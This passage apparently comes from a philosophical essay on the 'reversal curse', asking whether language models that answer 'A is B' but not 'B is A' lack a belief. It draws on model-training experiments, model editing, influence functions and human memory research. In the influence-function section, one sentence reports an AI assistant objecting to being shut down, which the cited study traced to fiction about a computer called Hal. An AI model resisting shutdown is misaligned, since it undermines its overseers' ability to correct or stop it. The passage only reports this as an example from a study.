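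This gives the two-beliefs verdict less support than it seems to, because reversing a sentence doesn't introduce a new way of thinking of anyone. Both sentences about Hawthorne present him once by name and once as the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". Frege's followers often test for a difference in content by asking whether a rational person who understands both sentences could accept one and doubt the other. Tom could do this with his two sentences about Catiline. It is hard to see how anyone looking at both "Hawthorne is the composer" and "the composer is Hawthorne" could do it. A person who has forgotten the composer's name has not come to doubt that the composer is Hawthorne. So a Fregean may count two contents here, but the usual test gives no reason to.

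Another option is to treat the content of a belief as a structure whose parts are objects and relations. If the order of the parts matters, then ⟨identity, Hawthorne, the composer⟩ and ⟨identity, the composer, Hawthorne⟩ are different contents, and a thinker might believe only one. But this order might come only from the words used to express the belief, so it is hard to show that it is part of what the thinker believes. Fodor and Pylyshyn make a related distinction in a footnote, between the structure of a mental representation and the structure of its content. Given that distinction, storing the two directions separately would not show that they differ in content.

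### Whether a relation differs from its converse

If belief contents are structured, it also matters whether "parent of" and "child of" stand for different relations. If they do, sentences that use them have different parts, which makes it easier to claim that the sentences express different beliefs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relations* (2016) uses the example of a cat on a mat to present three claims that can't all be true. First, "on top of" and "underneath" seem to be different relations, since the cat is on top of the mat but not underneath it. Second, the cat's being on top of the mat and the mat's being underneath the cat seem to be the same state of affairs. Third, many philosophers have thought that a single state can't arise from two different relations, because a state is built from its parts as a molecule is built from atoms.

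In *The Principles of Mathematics* (1903), Bertrand Russell considered a relation and its converse to be distinct, and the step from one to the other to be a genuine inference (Plate, 2024, *Quo Vadis, Metaphysics of Relations?*). This implies that "the cat is on the mat" and "the mat is under the cat" describe two states of affairs. A decade later, Russell had changed his mind and took "before" and "after" to stand for a single relation, which needs two words only because two events can occur in either order.

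The best-known argument for a single relation is in Williamson's *Converse relations* (1985). If "loves" stood for one relation and its converse were another, we could reinterpret the word to stand for the converse and also reverse the rule for which name goes with which side of the relation. Every sentence containing "loves" would keep its truth value, so nothing about how people use the word could settle which relation it stands for. According to Plate, Williamson's solution is that a relation is identical with its converse, and that "loves" and "is loved by" differ only in their conventions about which name fills which gap.

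Kit Fine argued in 2000 for relations that have no direction of their own, but others have since defended Russell's earlier view. Replying to Fine, Dixon defends the view that a relation and its converse are distinct. Plate doubts the principle that no state can arise from two relations. Without that principle, one can hold that "parent of" and "child of" are different relations that give rise to the same state of affairs.

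This debate gives little reason to split a belief about an invented celebrity into two, because the relation involved is identity. Even philosophers who think that other relations have distinct converses accept that identity is its own converse. To find two contents in "Hawthorne is the composer", one would need Russell's stronger claim, in the chapter *Relations*, that "aRb" and "bRa" are different propositions even when each implies the other.

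### Changing the relation and changing the order

If models failed reverse questions because they couldn't get from a relation to its converse, the metaphysics of converses might help to explain what they lack. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is why models fail by separating the choice of relation from the order of the names.

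Zhu and colleagues trained small models from scratch on computer-generated text about invented people. Each short paragraph described three people, all with jobs. Two of them had a relation that can be stated from either side, such as father and son, and one of those two had another relation to the third, such as friendship. For most groups, the training text included both "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A". For another 500 groups, it included only the first statement, in several wordings that all put A before B. Zhu and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about other groups and tested them on these 500.

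After training on "A is the father of B", a model can face four kinds of question.

| Question | Relation | Name given | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is the father of who? | as in training | A | B |
| Who is the son of A? | converse | A | B |
| Who is the father of B? | as in training | B | A |
| B is the son of who? | converse | B | A |

With 2,000 training groups, the models answered questions like "Who is the son of A?" correctly more than 95% of the time in the best settings, although no training text had called B the son of A. On questions like "Who is the father of B?", which use the same relation as the training text, their best score was about 50%. Whichever relation a question used, the models did much worse when it gave the name that came second in the training text than when it gave the first. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse comes mainly from the order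 in which models learn and produce words, and that the models do understand converse relations.

The results support the claim about order better than the claim about understanding. In the 500 test groups, A was related to only one other person, so a model could ignore the word "son" and give the name that usually followed A's. Models with 2,000 training groups also failed a direct test of whether they had learned the general rule. When the prompt included "A is the father of B" with new names, they almost never completed "B is the son of" correctly.

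With more training groups, the models learned to complete such sentences, and their scores rose suddenly from near zero to above 95%. But they remembered the test groups less well. With 200,000 training groups, they correctly answered fewer than 5% of questions like "Who is the son of A?", probably because, as Zhu and colleagues suggest, small models could not retain so many names. Models with more layers did better. In a run with 20,000 groups, the model learned the general rule first and got better at answering questions about remembered people later. This is the best sign in the study that a model can apply a rule about converses to facts it learned in training, though it comes from a single run on text produced from a few templates.

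The rule holds only in the invented world. In ordinary English, "A is the father of B" doesn't imply that B is A's son, because B may be a daughter. The generated text always paired "father" with "son" and "uncle" with "niece", and it assigned names without regard to sex, so a wife could have a man's name.

The model scored 50% on "Who is the father of B?", whereas GPT-3 scored zero on reverse questions about invented celebrities. A likely reason is that the sentences in each paragraph were in random order. If a paragraph mentioned B's job before saying that A was B's father, the model got some practice in producing A's name after B's. Berglund and colleagues put every fact in a separate document, so GPT-3 got no such practice.

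Zhu and colleagues also report that models did equally well on forward and reverse questions about jobs, and they attribute this to training text that mentioned the person and the job in both orders. But both kinds of question, "A's job is what?" and "What is the job of A?", give the person and ask for the job, so they don't test whether a model can name the person when given the job.

None of these doubts affects the comparison that matters most for premise 2. Changing the relation made little difference when the question still gave A, but giving B instead made a large difference. If we count two beliefs because "father of" and "son of" are different relations, then a model that answers "Who is the son of A?" seems to believe that B is A's son, which it never read. Yet it often fails to answer "Who is the father of B?", which asks about the relation it did read about. So if there are two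 beliefs here, the difference between the relations is not what distinguishes them.

### Beliefs as answers to questions

A different way of dividing beliefs fits the models' failures better. Seth Yalcin and Daniel Hoek have developed accounts on which people believe things relative to questions, where a question divides the possible situations into alternatives. "Who composed 'Abyssal Melodies'?" has a separate alternative for each person who might have composed it, such as Hawthorne or Barrington. "What is Uriah Hawthorne known for?" has alternatives such as composing "Abyssal Melodies" and swimming with the Kraken.

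Let p be the set of situations in which Hawthorne composed the piece and is known for it. Both questions can have p as their answer, but they place it among different rivals. If a belief consists of a question together with an answer, there are two beliefs here:

⟨Who composed "Abyssal Melodies"?, p⟩ and ⟨What is Hawthorne known for?, p⟩.

A model could have either belief without the other. On this account, premise 2 is true if it is about p alone and false if it is about beliefs. The account also treats the answers to "Who is the father of B?" and "Who is the son of A?" as separate beliefs, as the results of Zhu and colleagues seem to require.

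The view that beliefs follow questions still does not fit the evidence perfectly. Anyone who can say who composed "Abyssal Melodies" can also say whether Hawthorne composed it, and can pick him from a list of four possible composers. If beliefs follow questions, a model that can name Hawthorne without help should also be able to choose him from the list. Yet the models that Lin and colleagues trained with the description first could usually name the right person but not pick the name from a list. A defender can blame the multiple-choice format, but then the content of the question does not fully explain when the model succeeds.

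If every failed question revealed a missing belief, nobody could fail to remember something they believed. A person with a name on the tip of their tongue would lack the belief that answers the question, and would gain it when the name came back. An account that divides beliefs this way therefore needs some other reason to assign two questions to separate beliefs, such as a difference in what the person can do with the answers.

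### What is left of premise 2

The argument against belief uses premise 2 to move from what a model believes to what it should be able to answer. This step doesn't follow, even if "A is B" and "B is A" are one belief. Someone who can give a friend's address immediately may hesitate when asked who lives at that address. We can say they have a single belief about where the friend lives and still expect one question to bring it out more easily than the other.

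On the possible-situations account, "A is B" and "B is A" have the same content, so a model that believes Hawthorne is the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" also believes that the composer is Hawthorne. The usual Fregean test gives no reason to disagree. Anyone who counts answers to different questions as different beliefs must reject premise 2, and therefore the argument, because the reverse question would then test for a separate belief that the model may never have acquired.

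Those who keep the premise can still count a failed reverse question as evidence that the model lacks the belief, but they also need an assumption about how widely a believer must be able to use its beliefs. Premise 3 supplies that assumption, so the argument depends mostly on it.

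## How training stores a fact: one entry or two

When a model fails to answer a reverse question, it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether it stored the information it needed but failed to retrieve it, or never stored it. Looking at how training changes the model's weights helps.

### A model with four tokens

A very small model shows why next-token prediction stores a fact in one direction. Its vocabulary has four tokens, a, b, c and d, and its only weights are a table of sixteen numbers. The entry W[x, y] is a score for y as the token that follows x. The model turns scores into probabilities with the formula

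P(y | x) = exp(W[x, y]) / Σ exp(W[x, z]),

where the sum runs over all four tokens z. Every entry starts at zero, so every token has a probability of 0.25 whatever came before it.

Suppose we train this model on the text "a b". The quantity to reduce is −log P(b | a), which shrinks as b becomes more probable after a. One training step of size 1 adds 1 − P(b | a), or 0.75, to W[a, b]. It subtracts 0.25, the current probability, from each of the other three entries in row a. The new probability of b after a is

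e^0.75 / (e^0.75 + 3e^−0.25) ≈ 0.48.

A second step raises it to about 0.65, and further steps bring it close to 1.

The reverse question gives b and asks for a, so the answer depends on row b. Training on "a b" never changes row b, because P(b | a) depends only on row a. The probability of a after b therefore stays at 0.25.

If one number served as both W[a, b] and W[b, a], the same training step would also raise the probability of a after b, to about 0.41. However, word order usually matters in language. Zhu, Huang and colleagues point out in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) that a training method that treats both directions alike might teach a model to turn "John is tall" into "tall is John".

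### From the table to a transformer

Language models are transformers, networks that represent each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and revise these vectors through many layers. The same weights help process every text, with no separate row of weights for each token, so an update for "a b" also changes the model's predictions for many other texts. The update could raise the probability of a after b, and the toy model can't explain why it generally doesn't.

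Zhu, Huang and colleagues first analysed a model in which the score for y after x is xᵀΘy, where x and y are the tokens' vectors and Θ is a matrix of weights. If each vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the model is the table above. They proved that much the same happens with random vectors in many dimensions, where any two vectors are almost at right angles. The model can learn its training data as well as we like and still do badly on a reversal it has not seen, even if it has seen every other pair in both orders.

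They then analysed a one-layer transformer trained on three-token sentences, each consisting of an entity, a relation and another entity. The probability of the right answer approaches 1 in the trained direction, but in the reverse direction it never rises above 1/M, where M is the vocabulary size, so the model does no better than guessing.

This theorem explains why forward training doesn't change the reverse scores, but its simplifications limit what it shows about learning a rule. In the one-layer model, the prediction depends only on the entity in the prompt, not on the relation token. Such a model couldn't use the fact that "child of" is the converse of "parent of", whatever its training data contained. Zhu, Huang and colleagues therefore also trained a 24-layer transformer, giving it 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in only one. It learned its training sentences almost perfectly but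 did no better than chance on the missing reversals.

Ma and colleagues proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer with a slightly different structure. They represented the reverse relation by the exact opposite of the forward relation's vector, which gives the model some information about how the relations are connected. After forward training alone, the right answer to a reverse question still scores exactly the same as every wrong answer of the right type. If the model has learned the husbands of a hundred women, for example, it gives all hundred women the same score when asked for one man's wife. The proof assumes that the model attends equally to the entity and the relation, and that the training problem has a single best solution. Berglund and colleagues compared the probabilities of right and wrong names in GPT-3 and also found that the model did not favor the right ones.

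### Evidence from inside models

Research on how transformers store facts had suggested that the storage was one-way before anyone named the reversal curse. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that certain layers, which process each token's vector separately, work like a lookup table. Such a layer computes roughly

f(xKᵀ)V,

where x is the incoming vector, the rows of K are keys and the rows of V are values. The function f turns the match between x and each key into a weight for the corresponding value. On this proposal, a key responds to a pattern in the text so far, and its value makes the tokens that usually follow that pattern more probable. A key that responds to "Uriah Hawthorne" can bring up "Abyssal Melodies", but the layer has no way to start from the value and look up the key.

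Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched for such lookups in OpenAI's 1.5-billion-weight model GPT-2 XL. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and disturbed the vectors for the subject's name, which made the model less likely to answer "Seattle". They then restored parts of its internal activity one at a time to see which brought the answer back. Across 1,000 facts, restoring activity in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name had a large effect. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward layers, which the lookup-table proposal describes.

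To test this, they rewrote individual facts. They treated a weight matrix in one feed-forward layer as a memory, with the subject as the key and the new fact about it as the value. They then calculated a small change to the matrix that would make the key produce the value. An edit like this could make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris. In tests on thousands of false facts, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 96.4% of reworded prompts.

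These edits work in one direction. Meng and colleagues wrote that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. They noted this limitation but did not measure it. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) tested a range of editing methods and found that most did badly on reverse questions.

An edit that fails to change the answer to the reverse question is weaker evidence about ordinary training than it may seem. An edit designed to act on the subject's name could override a shared record whenever the name appears, without changing the record itself. The model would then still give the old answer to the reverse question, even though it had originally stored the fact only once.

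There is also evidence that transformers can store facts in a form that works both ways. In a bilinear representation, a matrix R represents a relation, and the score for "a stands in relation R to b" is aᵀRb. The converse relation has the matrix Rᵀ, and its score, bᵀRᵀa, is always the same number. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that such representations can develop when a model trains on a dataset of related facts. Models with them could infer reverse facts they had not seen, and an edit to one fact carried over to its reverse. Models without them showed the reversal curse, and their edits did not carry over.

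Influence functions provide evidence about ordinary training that doesn't depend on editing. They estimate how a model's weights and outputs would change if its training data included an additional text. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied them to models with up to 52 billion weights. Larger models were less sensitive to wording than smaller ones. For the largest model, the most influential texts were often related to an output in meaning but shared few words with it. When an AI assistant objected to being shut down, for instance, the most influential text was a passage of fiction about a computer called Hal. Yet even for the larger models, a text's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order.

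Influence functions have serious weaknesses. Grosse and colleagues warned that the method probably misses large reorganisations in what a model has learned, and they could search only a fraction of the training data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that it performed poorly in most of their tests, partly because changes in weights don't always correspond to changes in behaviour. The result about order is credible mainly because the fine-tuning experiments, which don't use influence functions, support it.

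### Supplying the missing direction

Researchers have found several ways to make models answer reverse questions. If a model altered in one of these ways stored each fact as a single entry and used it in both directions, that would give some support to the idea that an ordinary model also has the entry but can't retrieve it in one direction.

The most direct remedy is to train on reversed text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, once as written and once in reverse order, keeping the words within a name or short phrase in their normal order. One example sentence begins with Cruise's name and ends with his mother's. The reversed version begins with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and ends with "Cruise", which trains the model to predict the son's name after the mother's. For invented celebrities, reverse training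 raised a 7-billion-weight model's score on reverse questions from 0% to 99% for facts trained name first, and from 4% to 70% for facts trained description first.

This remedy works by adding the missing order to the training data, so it gives no reason to think that the model already had a two-way record. The models also learned quite a narrow kind of recall. Another experiment trained models on biographies of invented people that began with the person's name. When the training data also included the biographies in reversed chunks, a model could produce the full name 99.8% of the time when given all six details about a person, but never when given only the date of birth. In the reversed text, the name came after all the other details, and the model seems to have learned to produce it only from the whole set.

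Ma and colleagues found a less direct remedy, which they call an identity bridge. They add training statements that link a name to itself, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". These statements don't mention Bob, and the model is never trained to produce Alice's name when given Bob's. They nevertheless proved that the bridge makes the margin on reverse questions positive in their one-layer transformer.

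A simplified case shows why. Take one pair, a and b, and put the model's scores in a table.

| Name given | Score for a | Score for b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 |
| b | x | 1 |

The forward fact requires a high score for b given a, and the identity statements require high scores for a given a and for b given b. The training data don't determine x, the score for the reverse fact. But among the tables that fit the data, training in this model favours the one with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of a matrix's size that tends to be low when its rows follow a common pattern. The norm is about 2.24 when x is 0 and falls to its minimum of 2 when x is 1, so training gives the reverse fact a high score too. Without the identity statements, the two scores that link a name to itself would be zero. The norm would then be 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x is zero, so x would stay there.

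The remedy is less reliable in a real language model. The billion-weight model, which learned 100 invented marriages, had a 50% success rate. It got nearly all of the reverse questions right when the names were single tokens, but only 10% when they were three tokens long. The wording of the bridge also mattered, since "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work. Some models instead learned to repeat the name in the question, so they answered "Bob" when asked who Bob's wife was.

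### Predicting hidden words

Other remedies change what the model has to predict. Lv and colleagues had already traced the reversal curse partly to the training objective. Coda-Forno and colleagues examined what models store when that objective changes, using two methods that hide some words in a text and train the model to restore them. In one, a bidirectional model sees the words on both sides of each gap. In the other, a left-to-right model first reads a copy of the text with gaps and then predicts the complete text.

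In each dataset, the models saw many facts in both orders, which gave them a chance to learn that the facts were reversible. The test used facts they had seen in only one order. Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction scored close to 0% on these, while models trained with hidden words did much better.

| Kind of fact | Bidirectional model | Left-to-right model | Either model, first item never hidden |
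|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

In the last column, training never hid the first item, so the model never had to restore it. The bidirectional model could still see both items while it restored the others, but this did not help it produce the first item in answer to a reverse question. When training never hid the second item, the model couldn't produce that item even in answer to a forward question, so the problem is not specific to reversal. A model apparently has to be trained to produce a word and cannot learn to do so just from seeing it in the input.

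The repaired models distinguished the valid reversal from one that swaps the roles, so they did more than associate two words. After learning that "femp are more dangerous than glon", they did not complete "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp".

Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked inside these models for a single record of each fact. They compared a model's internal state just before it answered a forward question with its state just before it answered the matching reverse question, and found the two far apart. They also tested whether a fixed transformation might connect them, much as the step from "man" to "king" resembles the step from "woman" to "queen" in some models. If so, the difference between a fact's forward and reverse states should have a recognisable pattern. A simple classifier found no such pattern. In the left-to-right model, it couldn't distinguish these differences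 from those between unrelated facts. In the bidirectional model, its main error was to mix them up with differences between facts about the same subject.

These results suggest, on limited evidence, that the models added a second entry for the reverse direction. The distances come from only 20 facts, and the classifier could detect only linear patterns, so it might have missed a more complicated link between the directions. For the nonsense words and celebrities, the two training methods also used different pretrained models, which makes them hard to compare. Finally, the states came from just before an answer, when the model was about to produce A in one direction and B in the other, so even a model with a single record might have been in quite different states.

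Masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in gaps in any order, test how far training on hidden words can unite the two directions. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* argues that this training doesn't fully explain why these models do better at reversal. Training on "A is B" with A hidden teaches a model to recover A from a B that comes later in the sentence. In "B is A", the model has to recover A from a B that comes earlier, which it hasn't practiced.

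The proposed answer is that the model stores what B indicates separately from where B appears. In a one-layer model, the contribution of B to the score for A is

α × Y[A, B],

where Y[A, B] measures how strongly B supports A, and α is the amount of attention that the gap gives to B's position. Training on one word order increases Y[A, B], and the model can use the same number in the other word order if it still attends to B. In experiments with one order in training, one-layer diffusion models answered between 34% and 56% of reverse questions correctly, and a one-layer left-to-right model answered none. When the researchers changed how the model encoded positions, so that attention depended less on which side B was on, reverse accuracy rose above 99%.

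Different word orders share this store, but each direction of recall uses its own number in it. Y[A, B] helps the model get from B to A, and Y[B, A] helps it get from A to B. Training with hidden words can increase both numbers, because it sometimes hides A and sometimes hides B. The theory therefore fits the two-entry picture quite well, even though it describes the storage as shared.

Diffusion models don't fully avoid the problem either. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether a reverse association is available in a model from whether a question can retrieve it. An edited diffusion model may still fail on the reverse question because the edit takes effect only for the item it was fitted to. The proposed remedy is to build keys from both sides of the statement, which again means writing the fact twice.

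### Binding two appearances of one thing

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that most remedies avoid the underlying problem because they don't integrate the two directions. They trace the reversal curse to the binding problem, the question of how a brain or neural network combines scattered information about a thing into a whole.

Wang and Sun suggest that transformers fail at this in two ways, one of which they call inconsistency. A transformer represents Hawthorne in its lower layers when his name is in the input, and in its upper layers when it is about to output his name. If these representations have little in common, what the model learns about Hawthorne as a subject won't be connected to Hawthorne as an answer.

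The other failure, entanglement, occurs when learning about one thing disturbs the representation of another. Let α and β be the patterns of activity that two names produce in a layer, and let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients for the two things they name, so that −g₁ and −g₂ are the changes that would most reduce the error. In a simplified analysis, a training step of size η changes the representation of the first thing by

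−η‖α‖²g₁ − η(α·β)g₂.

The second term is interference, which grows with the overlap α·β between the patterns. A fact stored about one person may therefore interfere with recalling a fact about someone with a similar name.

To test this account, Wang and Sun first gave every entity its own vector, so the model did not have to recognise names. Standard transformers then learned to reverse facts well, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. This measure is 1 when the right answer always comes first and 0.5 when it always comes second. When the same entities had two-token names that shared parts with other names, reverse accuracy was 0.0%.

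The success with separate vectors shows that a transformer trained on next-token prediction can sometimes learn to reverse, which is hard to reconcile with some of the other results. Zhu, Huang and colleagues also used single-token entities, as did Coda-Forno and colleagues in their abstract dataset, but ordinary training failed in both cases. The amount of data may explain the first failure, since Wang and Sun trained on thousands of entities and Zhu, Huang and colleagues on a few hundred. It is a less convincing explanation of the second, where the model saw almost 40,000 sequences. Wang and Sun also trained for three million steps and reported the best result from any point in training, which may have made a difference.

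One proposed design has the model predict an internal representation of the answer rather than its name. That representation comes from the same part of the network that recognises the entity in a question, so the model has to represent the entity the same way in questions and answers. This model learned to reverse facts with ordinary names, but deeper versions failed when many entities shared parts of their names. Adding a memory layer that keeps names apart largely solved that problem.

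Wang and Sun acknowledge that they had to build in much of the solution by hand. They knew where in the network each entity's representation would form, and their memory layer requires every name to refer to a different thing, so synonyms would cause problems. Still, their model could reverse facts it had seen in only one order, so training in one direction must have improved recall in the other, as happens in the toy model when W[a, b] and W[b, a] are a single number. Along with the work of Kim and colleagues, this is the best evidence that a network can learn a fact once and use it both ways.

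### Storage and belief

A single entry for both directions would best fit the view that the model has one belief it can reach from only one direction, while separate entries fit better with the view that there are two beliefs and the model lacks one. For models with ordinary training, the evidence favours separate entries. Training on the forward direction usually leaves scores on reverse questions unchanged, so there would be no second entry for the model to retrieve, even with a better reverse question. Such a question could only help by leading the model back to the forward entry, as when a model proposes names and checks what it knows about each.

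However, two entries need not make two beliefs, since people may also store the same fact more than once. A woman might remember her address both as a phrase she says aloud and as something she writes on forms, and still have one belief about where she lives. Coda-Forno and colleagues take a similar view of their bidirectional model. They write that, judging by its behaviour, one could say it has learned the fact in a general way, and that whether it uses separate memories is "an implementation debate".

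The number of entries can also be unclear. In the two-by-two table above, when x is 1, every score is 1. We can describe this as four separate scores, two of which record the forward and reverse facts, or as the single pattern (1, 1) multiplied by itself, which yields all four scores. Both descriptions are exact, and the numbers don't make either one the right way to count beliefs.

Whether the entries change together may matter more. If the woman moves house, she will soon both say and write the new address, and if she writes the old one out of habit, she will recognise the mistake. Suppose an edited model says that the Space Needle is in Paris but still names it when asked for Seattle's best-known landmark. It is easier to say that the model has revised one belief and kept another than to say what single belief it has.

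Edits are an artificial way to change a model's answers, so a fairer test would use ordinary training. Researchers could train one of the repaired models, which answer in both directions, on a correction in one order only. If its answers changed in both directions, the two entries would be working as one belief, even if they were stored far apart in the model.

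## How far human memory for pairs runs both ways

Long before language models existed, psychologists debated whether people store a learned pair as one memory or two. Their findings bear on the argument against belief in language models because we accept that people have beliefs. If people too can often recall B from A but not A from B, then one-way recall is poor evidence that a belief is missing.

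Berglund and colleagues assumed that people don't have this problem. They wrote that someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can also say who the first woman in space was. Golovneva and colleagues wrote that a child can learn general rules of this kind from a few examples. Neither group tested people, and research on human memory only partly supports their claims.

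### One link or two

In a paired-associate experiment, subjects study pairs of words, usually unrelated ones such as "absence" and "hollow". The experimenter then shows one word of each pair and asks for the other. The test is forward if the word shown came first during study, and backward if it came second.

According to the independent-association hypothesis, studying a pair of words, A and B, forms one link from A to B and another from B to A, and one link can be strong while the other is weak. In 1962 the psychologists Asch and Ebenholtz instead proposed associative symmetry, the hypothesis that the two words join into a single whole and either word can bring back all of it.

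Kahana (2002), in *Associative symmetry and memory theory*, reviewed decades of attempts to determine whether one link serves both directions or each direction has its own independent link. Most compared average accuracy, and most found that people did about as well backward as forward, regardless of how often they had seen the pairs or how long they waited for the test. But equal averages fit both hypotheses, so distinguishing them requires comparing forward and backward recall for each pair. For example, someone might recall half the pairs in each direction. If one link serves both directions, they will recall the same half each time. If the links are independent, they will recall about a quarter of the pairs in both directions, a quarter only forward, a quarter only backward and a quarter in neither.

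Kahana expressed both hypotheses in a single equation. Words are vectors, and studying a pair (a, b) adds to a memory matrix W the amount

γ_f b aᵀ + γ_b a bᵀ,

where γ_f and γ_b are the strengths of the forward and backward links. Multiplying W by a then gives roughly γ_f b, and multiplying it by b gives roughly γ_b a. If the two strengths vary independently from pair to pair, the links are independent. If they are equal and always rise and fall together, memory is symmetric. Without the second term, only forward recall is possible, as in the four-token model trained on "a b".

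To measure how closely the two directions agree, Kahana tested every pair twice. Fifteen students studied lists of twelve noun pairs, reading each pair aloud from left to right. They then did a distracting visual task, took a test on all the pairs, did more of the visual task, and took a second test. The second test went in the same direction as the first for half the pairs and in the opposite direction for the rest.

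On the first test, the students recalled 56.9% of the words forward and 56.5% backward. Kahana then measured the agreement between the two tests with Yule's Q,

Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc),

where a is now the number of pairs recalled on both tests, d the number recalled on neither, and b and c the numbers recalled on only one. In the example of someone who recalls half the pairs, Q would be 1 for a single link and 0 for independent links. The students' average was 0.88 when both tests went in the same direction and 0.91 when the direction changed. A student's success in getting from "absence" to "hollow" predicted success in getting back about as well as it predicted success on a repeat of the same test.

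Aenugu and Huber (2021), in *Asymmetric Weights and Retrieval Practice in an Autoassociative Neural Network Model*, reanalysed these data and reached a different conclusion. A student who studies one pair attentively and another carelessly tends to recall the first in both directions and the second in neither, even if the forward and backward links are separate. Recalling a pair on the first test also strengthens it for the second. Kahana knew of both problems, so he used the same-direction tests as a comparison. Aenugu and Huber instead fitted a neural network model to each student's answers, with one parameter for how closely the strengths of the two links agreed. When the model learned nothing from the first test, this parameter averaged 0.94, but the model couldn't reproduce the results of second tests in the opposite direction. When the model did learn from the first test, it fitted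 the data much better, and the parameter averaged 0.45 and was zero for some students.

The students' response times also suggested separate links for the two directions. After a correct answer on the first test, students were faster on the second only if it tested the pair in the same direction. With 72 pairs per student and four parameters to fit, the estimates for individual students can't be very precise, but the difference in speed doesn't depend on those estimates.

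Researchers therefore have not settled whether people store a word pair as one link or two, though nobody disputes that people recall such pairs about as often backward as forward. If Aenugu and Huber are right, people do this with partly separate links. Separate storage would then be normal in minds that have beliefs, so finding it in a language model would be weak evidence that the model lacks a belief.

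Kahana's point about averages also applies to models. A model could score equally well on forward and reverse questions even if it stored a separate link for each direction. Comparing the two questions fact by fact would help only partly, because a model would recall facts that appear often on the web in both directions, just as people do with carefully studied word pairs.

### Pairs that people recall unevenly

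Some experiments find a forward advantage. Many early ones used the anticipation method, in which subjects see the first word of a pair and try to say the second before it appears, so they say the second word many times but never the first. Asch and Ebenholtz argued that this makes the second word easier to come up with, whatever the cue. When later experiments used each word as the cue in one pair and the answer in another, recall was symmetric. Chaudhry and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash practice in producing the answers, but this did not remove the reversal curse.

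Kahana describes a 1969 study by Lockhart in which people learned pairs of an adjective and a noun. They recalled the other word better when the noun was the cue, regardless of which word had come first.

Practice can also make recall faster in one direction than the other. In a 1970 experiment, Waugh had subjects learn a list of pairs and then go through it fifteen times forward and fifteen times backward. They got faster over the first five or six forward rounds, but when the direction changed, they slowed almost to their original speed. Waugh suggested that the association is symmetric but the skill of retrieving it is not. Someone who thinks a model has one belief that it can retrieve in only one direction could say much the same about the model. Waugh's subjects only slowed down, though, while models usually fail when asked the reverse question.

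We can better judge whether two entries work as one belief by whether they change together than by where they are stored. Popov, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested something close to this in people in *Semantic knowledge influences whether novel episodic associations are represented symmetrically or asymmetrically*. They tested each pair up to eight times, switching direction each time and showing the right answer after every attempt. If giving "teacher" and asking for "classroom" strengthens a single link, people should do better on the next test, which gives "classroom" and asks for "teacher". If it strengthens only one of two links, performance should stay level when the direction changes and improve when the original direction returns, so a graph of performance across tests would look like a staircase.

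Recall of unrelated pairs, such as "baker" and "mountain", improved steadily, as expected if a single link serves both directions. Recall of related pairs, such as "teacher" and "classroom", improved in steps. In the second experiment, with 30 students and a wider range of words, accuracy on unrelated pairs rose by 24 percentage points from the first test to the second, which reversed the direction. Accuracy on related pairs rose by only 3 points, which could be chance, and then by 9 points on the third test, when the original direction returned.

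Popov and colleagues suggest that people store the relation along with the words, and that the relation differs depending on which word they start from. For example, a school is a workplace for a teacher, while a teacher works in a school. This resembles the view that a relation and its converse are distinct. Facts about who composed what also involve a relation, so memory for them may be more like memory for related pairs such as "teacher" and "classroom" than for unrelated pairs such as "baker" and "mountain".

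Even so, the staircase differs greatly from the reversal curse. On related pairs, the students did about as well on the first backward test as on the forward test before it. They also knew before the experiment that teachers and classrooms go together, so the result doesn't show what happens to a fact that someone has just learned in one order.

### Alphabets, song lyrics and digit lists

The alphabet is the most familiar example of one-way recall in people. Berglund and colleagues mention that people recite it more slowly backward than forward, and the same goes for poems. Golovneva and colleagues illustrate the reversal curse with song lyrics, which two capable models could produce in order but not in reverse. Most people would probably also struggle to recite lyrics in reverse.

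Many people work out which letter comes before Q by starting a few letters earlier and reciting until they reach it, much as Gemini searched for the free-diver. People who need to do this still know that P comes before Q.

Psychologists have also studied backward recall by asking people to repeat short lists, often of digits, in order or in reverse soon after seeing or hearing them. Berglund and colleagues cite several studies in which people found the backward direction harder. In one, Li and Lewandowsky (1995) found that changing the visual and spatial features of the material affected backward recall but not forward recall. Such results have led some researchers to think the two directions depend on different mechanisms.

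However, a list is a poor comparison for a single fact. To reverse a list of seven digits, a person has to find six predecessors in a row while keeping track of the rest. The person also has to learn the order of the digits, whereas "Hawthorne is the composer" can be reworded as "The composer is Hawthorne" without changing the fact.

Memory seems to treat pairs differently from even slightly longer sequences. People recall pairs about equally well in either direction, which Caplan et al. (2006) call one of the most striking findings about pairs. But Kahana and Caplan (2002), in *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of series lists*, found that people recall better forward than backward in lists and in groups of only three words. When people recall a list in any order, they are about twice as likely to move from a word to the one after it as to the one before it.

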